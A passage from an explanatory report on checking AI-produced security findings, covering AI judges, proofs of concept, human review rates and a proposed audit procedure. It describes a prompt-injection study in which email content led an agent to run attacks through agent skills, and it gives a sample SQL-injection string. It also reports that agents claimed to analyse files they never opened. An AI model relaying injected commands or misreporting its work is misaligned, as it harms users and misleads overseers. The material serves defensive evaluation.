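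|---|---|---|
| The auditor model reads the code again | The claim survives a second reading by the same model | The model can repeat its mistake |
| A second model judges the finding | A model with partly different weaknesses agrees | Both models can make the same mistake |
| A conventional tool traces the data | Under the tool's rules, data can flow from a source to a sink | A guard that the tool doesn't recognise may block the flow |
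| A proof of concept runs | The code misbehaves under the conditions of the test | Those conditions may never arise in real use |
| An expert decides | Someone who understands the program's purpose considers the flaw real | Experts make mistakes and disagree |

Having the same model reread its findings is cheap, but an agent tends to confirm its own findings, so Cloudflare uses separate agents as validators. Asking a model to reconsider can also introduce errors. In a preliminary experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a model judged 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a flawed function and its repaired version. When asked to revisit its verdicts, the model changed seven, and five of those changes wrongly flagged a repaired function as flawed.

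A conventional tool is unlikely to repeat a model's mistake, but its report of a dangerous path is not proof that the path exists. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scanned a registry of 48,682 agent skills. These are packages of scripts and instructions that give an AI agent a new ability, such as booking travel. CodeQL's own queries flagged 674 skills in which outside data seemed to reach an operation that runs commands or code. Manual review confirmed 276 of them, or 41%.

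A model combined with a tool may also accept the tool's errors. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao gave auditor models notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. Some notes falsely listed a missing guard as present, and others falsely listed an existing guard as missing. The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the guard and find it. A company that feeds a scanner's output to an auditor model should therefore worry more about code the scanner marks as safe than about its warnings.

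Experts can weigh all of this evidence against the program's purpose, but they also disagree. Two researchers, each with more than five years' experience, independently labelled the 848 skills that the whole code scan had flagged. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.645, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of 150 skills, 17 of their 30 disagreements were about whether an attacker, or only the system's operator, could influence a particular setting. They agreed perfectly on simpler questions, such as whether a program prints a real password. Reviewers of the order service would avoid much of this disagreement if the company first wrote down who controls each input.

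### When a proof of concept misleads

A proof of concept shows that something goes wrong when the code runs, which no amount of reading can do. But the test may leave out the part of the program that prevents the attack. Suppose the order service contains these two functions:

```python
def find_orders(customer):
    return run_query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % customer)

def orders_page(request):
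    customer = request.args["customer"]
    if not customer.isalpha():
        return "Invalid name"
    return find_orders(customer)
```

A proof of concept that calls `find_orders` directly with `x' OR '1'='1` gets everybody's orders. A visitor who types the same text into the web address gets an error, because `orders_page` accepts only letters. The test shows a weakness, which the company may want to fix in case a future page calls `find_orders` without that check. To show a vulnerability, the proof of concept would have to send its input to the web address, as an attacker would.

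Flaws that can be exploited in a direct test may be much harder to reach through an AI agent, as Li, Guo and colleagues' study of agent skills shows. They first used a test program to feed harmless attack data to skills in a sandbox, and could exploit 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code. They then placed the attack in outside content, such as an email, and let an AI agent read it and decide how to run the skill. In a sample of 200 flagged skills, the attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5% of cases.

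These percentages exaggerate the difference, because many of the 200 flagged skills had no real flaw. If real flaws were as common among these 200 as among all the flagged skills, about 74 had one, and the attack reached roughly one in seven of those. The agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and a newer agent might relay more or fewer attacks.

In the same experiment, the attack ran for 48.5% of the sampled skills, nearly always before the skill had started. The agent typed its commands into a shell, a program that interprets commands, and the shell executed the attack while preparing the skill's input. Someone who saw only that the attack had worked would have blamed the skill. The researchers found the real cause by repeating the test with a tool that passed the input on as plain text. For an ordinary finding, it would often be enough to repair the claimed flaw and run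 the proof of concept again. If the attack still works, the flaw was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

A failed proof of concept is weaker evidence against a flaw than a successful one is for it, because the person or agent may have chosen the wrong input or set up the program incorrectly. Theori kept only the flaws it could demonstrate, so it may have discarded some real ones.

### What an AI judge discards

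Writing proofs of concept and consulting experts takes time, so many systems use a second model to remove false positives first. Li, Guo and colleagues measured the downside of this filtering on 848 skills that their code scan had flagged, 315 of which manual review had confirmed. They compared three automatic filters with the manual review results. One was an ordinary program that removed two well-known harmless patterns. The other two were AI judges, one that saw the lines around the suspicious operation and one that saw the whole function.

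The last two columns below follow from the precision and the share of real flaws kept.

| Filter | Precision | Real flaws kept | False alarms per 100 real flaws flagged | Real flaws lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 100% | about 169 | 0 |
| Static filter | 41.9% | 99.7% | about 138 | under 1 |
| AI judge, nearby lines | 60.0% | 90.5% | about 60 | about 10 |
| AI judge, whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% | about 32 | about 37 |

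The static filter loses only about one of the 315 real flaws. Per 100 real flaws, the judge given nearby lines removes 78 more false alarms than the filter does, but loses about 9 more real flaws. Many companies would accept that. Switching to the judge given the whole function removes only 28 more false alarms and loses 27 more real flaws, or about one real flaw for each false alarm. If a warning takes 25 minutes to check, the company would save less than an hour of work for each additional flaw it missed.

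Surprisingly, the judge that was given more code missed more flaws. The study doesn't explain this, but a longer function may contain more code that the judge mistakes for a guard. The models that cleared the WordPress plugin Responsive Lightbox made this kind of mistake.

The judge also missed real flaws in a second test, on 433 possible leaks of passwords and keys. It missed 5 or 6 of the 22 real leaks, and its precision was between 81% and 89%. The researchers decided that no automatic check was good enough to replace manual review.

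Liu and Böhme saw an even larger loss when they added three agents to debate and filter the findings of CREED, their system for inferring developers' assumptions. Findings per known flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, which would leave a person much less to read, but the system found only 18 of the 50 known flaws, down from 39.

A company can limit such losses by using a judge to rank findings instead of deleting them. A person would then start with the findings that the judge accepted and read the others as time allows. Neither study tested this, but it would at least keep the rejected flaws in the report.

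### Why judging is easier when the flaw is known

Other results make AI judges look much more reliable. Liu and Böhme used GPT-5.4 to decide which findings described the known flaws in their test, and compared its decisions on a random sample of 50 findings with those of two doctoral students in security. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the model's decisions matched theirs on 48. In the other two cases, the model rejected a finding the students had accepted. The researchers also checked every match the model had accepted in the main experiment and found only one wrong.

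The model had an easier task than a judge of new findings. It received the published description of the flaw, the programmer's message about the fix and the fix itself, and had to decide whether a finding described the same problem, mainly by comparing two explanations. A judge of the six findings on the order service has no such description and must work out from the code whether there is a problem at all, which may mean finding a guard in another file.

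The agreement of 48 out of 50 is also a little less impressive than it looks, because most findings in the test did not match the known flaw, and a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students most of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 86% to 99%. The result is a good reason to use an AI judge to score a benchmark, but it is little evidence of how well the judge would triage a new audit.

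### Flaws that never reach a judge

All five checks start from a finding, so, like any triage, they can only keep or lose what the audit found:

final recall = recall of the audit × share of real flaws that the check keeps.

For example, if an audit reports 60% of the real flaws and a judge keeps 90.5% of those, the final report contains about 54% of the real flaws. It may be much more precise and will look more trustworthy, but it omits more real flaws than the original audit did.

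To find flaws that an audit missed, people have to check code where it reported none. Li, Guo and colleagues did this for the 15,320 code-containing skills that the first stage of their scan had excluded. They wrote additional search rules, reviewed a sample of the matches and estimated that the stage had missed about 39 flawed skills. Almost all of these were missed because the scan had ignored JavaScript files with the less common endings `.mjs` and `.cjs`. After adding these files, the researchers confirmed 32 more flawed skills.

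They also read a random sample of 200 excluded skills and found one missed flaw. Random reading is an inefficient way to find rare flaws, but it can help estimate an upper limit on how many there are. Based on this sample, probably at most about 2.4% of the excluded skills were flawed. That could still be more than 300 skills, so a small random sample can't show that no flaws remain.

### What human checking costs and how often it happens

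Manual checking is slow, though the time varies greatly with the code. In their comparison of eleven tools, Li and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per warning, often in very large projects. Li, Guo and colleagues labelled 3,428 cases in about two person-months, or roughly six minutes per case. Their cases were mostly in small packages, and they had written their criteria in advance.

People often leave the job to agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of 33,596 that agents had written, 61.38% got no review. To compare agents with people, the researchers looked at projects that had pull requests from both:

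| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 28.92% | 34.52% |
| Reviewed only by agents (share of those reviewed) | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34.29% | 21.86% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent-written pull requests and 31% of all human-written ones, including those that got no review. The low share of reviews by people alone therefore doesn't mean that people ignored code because an agent had written it. The main difference is that agents also reviewed more of the agent-written code.

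Human reviewers' comments differed more between agent-written and human-written code than their rate of participation did. About 26% of their comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The remaining comments include thanks and bare approvals, so the number of human reviews overstates how much people examined. But the person who started the agent may have read the code carefully without leaving a comment.

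Reviewers say that AI-written code needs more evidence. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. When asked how AI-written pull requests had changed their communication, 60% of those who gave a substantive answer mentioned asking for validation, such as tests or proof that somebody had run the code. About 38% described having to reconstruct a change's purpose or missing project knowledge, and 29% wanted a person to take responsibility for the change. Some had become suspicious of AI-written tests, which can pass without testing anything useful.

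These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But the survey fits the GitHub record in one respect. In the survey, 78% said that more pull requests now needed review, and reviewers have no more hours in the day to review them.

The main argument of *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security firm SRLabs, is that AI makes code and findings easier to produce without a similar growth in the number of experts who can tell whether either is right. SRLabs recommends that nobody work on a finding until it comes with a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument for how an attacker's data reaches the dangerous operation. It also advises limiting the number of findings per code change, because people learn to ignore a tool that reports too much.

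### Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

A person who checks findings may still defer to the auditor. In the most relevant experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed some code on their own and some with a review that appeared to come from GPT-4. On average, they kept 89% of the issues in that review, and they concentrated on the places it pointed out. They saved no time, because they still had to verify its comments.

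Many of the issues may have been real, so the 89% alone doesn't show that the developers trusted the AI too much. Their narrower attention is more worrying, because a reviewer who examines only the places listed in a report will miss any flaws elsewhere.

Experiments outside programming show that an AI's explanation can help people or mislead them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. When they saw its explanations, they answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

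Explanations did more harm in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where people checked AI answers about documents. People who saw an AI's explanation decided quickly but relied on it too much and were less accurate. Those who saw relevant passages from the document were faster than people given the whole text and about as accurate.

For code, the equivalent of a relevant passage is the lines that a finding depends on. The company could ask a programmer to read those lines and write down a verdict before reading the auditor's explanation. This is a guess based on experiments on other tasks, but it would take little effort to try.

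The order of work also matters for whole audits, because an expert who reads the AI's report first may let it decide where to look. SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) explains that the firm's experts finish their own audit before an AI looks for flaws they missed. At the time, about 80% of the AI's findings were false, and all the AI tools missed most of the critical flaws the experts had found. The AI did find a handful of real problems that the experts had overlooked. Models have improved considerably since June 2025, so the 80% figure is out of date, but the reason for having experts go first still applies.

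### The case for less human checking

There are good arguments against having people check everything. Experts disagree about findings and can miss flaws. Two UDisks developers approved the change that introduced the flaws Claude later missed. Human review is also expensive, and a team that must check every trivial warning has less time for serious ones. AI verdicts can be fairly accurate, as Codex's were in the comparison of eleven tools.

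*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a review prepared by an AI to an assistant they had to question themselves. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. It doesn't show that the AI-prepared reviews were better.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a named person decides whether the AI's review is enough, based on how critical or complex the change is. This seems sensible for the order service, because an error in the code that decides who may see an order must be found before a customer complains, while a wrong button colour can wait. The person should base the decision on what the code does rather than on the auditor's severity ratings, which were often wrong in Project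 Glasswing.

Another way to save time is to let an agent change the code without first confirming that the finding is real. For small changes with good tests, this may well be quicker than investigating, and an unnecessary null-pointer check usually does little harm. But a mistaken repair can break working code, as in the Vendetect case, so somebody has to trust the tests to catch it, and the model that wrote the code may have written the tests too.

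### A checking procedure

The evidence suggests a procedure in which people spend most of their time on critical code and on what the audit did not report. Researchers have tested parts of it, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|
| Keep a log of files opened and searches run | Researchers have used logs to expose unread files and failed searches, but not measured the benefit to companies |
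| Plant known flaws to estimate recall | Tested, and planted flaws tend to make recall look too high |
| Demand evidence for every "safe" verdict and check it separately | Partly tested, with a clear gain for one model and an uncertain one for another |
| List what the auditor did not understand | Not tested |
| Have a person read the critical code, even after a clean report | Supported by auditors' experience, not by a controlled experiment |

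The log should come from the program that runs the agent, not from the agent's own summary, since agents have claimed to analyse files they never opened. A script can compare the log with the project's file list and print the files the agent never read. Someone should also check the agent's searches for critical operations, because a mistyped search can return nothing even when the code contains them. These checks quickly show where a clean report has no basis.

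Next, a programmer can plant flaws in a copy of the program and have the auditor examine it without telling the auditor about them. If the auditor finds 16 of 20, its estimated recall on those flaws is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The company should treat this estimate as optimistic, because models in the experiment on outdated documents found planted errors far more often than real ones. The test would be more realistic if the programmer brought back the project's own past flaws by undoing their fixes, provided that the auditor can't see the project's history. A low score is more informative than a high one, because an auditor that misses obvious planted flaws is unlikely to do better on subtle real ones.

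The auditor should name the guard for each critical operation it calls safe, the lines that contain the guard and the path on which it applies. Liu and Gao found that instructing a model to doubt claims of safety was unreliable, because their best instruction failed when they repeated the test on new code. It worked better to check each claim in a separate call to the model and then show the auditor the claims found to be false. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions with false claims of safety, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and it did not reduce accuracy when the claims were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

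The separate check is important because a form with a box for every guard could make the audit worse. In Liu and Gao's preliminary experiment, the model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without help, but only 5 or 6 when it had to work through a checklist of possible problems. With the checklist, it called more functions safe.

The auditor should also list what it could not determine, such as a library whose code was missing or a business rule that nobody had written down. The list may omit things the model misinterpreted without detecting the error, and an empty list for a large program is suspicious. Even an incomplete list is useful, because the company may be able to supply a missing rule in a sentence.

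Finally, a person should read the code whose failure would do the most damage. In the order service, this is the login, the payments and every place that decides who may see or change an order. Ideally, the person reads it before seeing the audit and can then explain, without the AI's help, why one customer can't open another's order. SRLabs recommends a similar check for changes to permissions and payments, along with at least one test of something the program must refuse. For example, a test could log in as Ann, request one of Bob's orders and fail if the service shows it.
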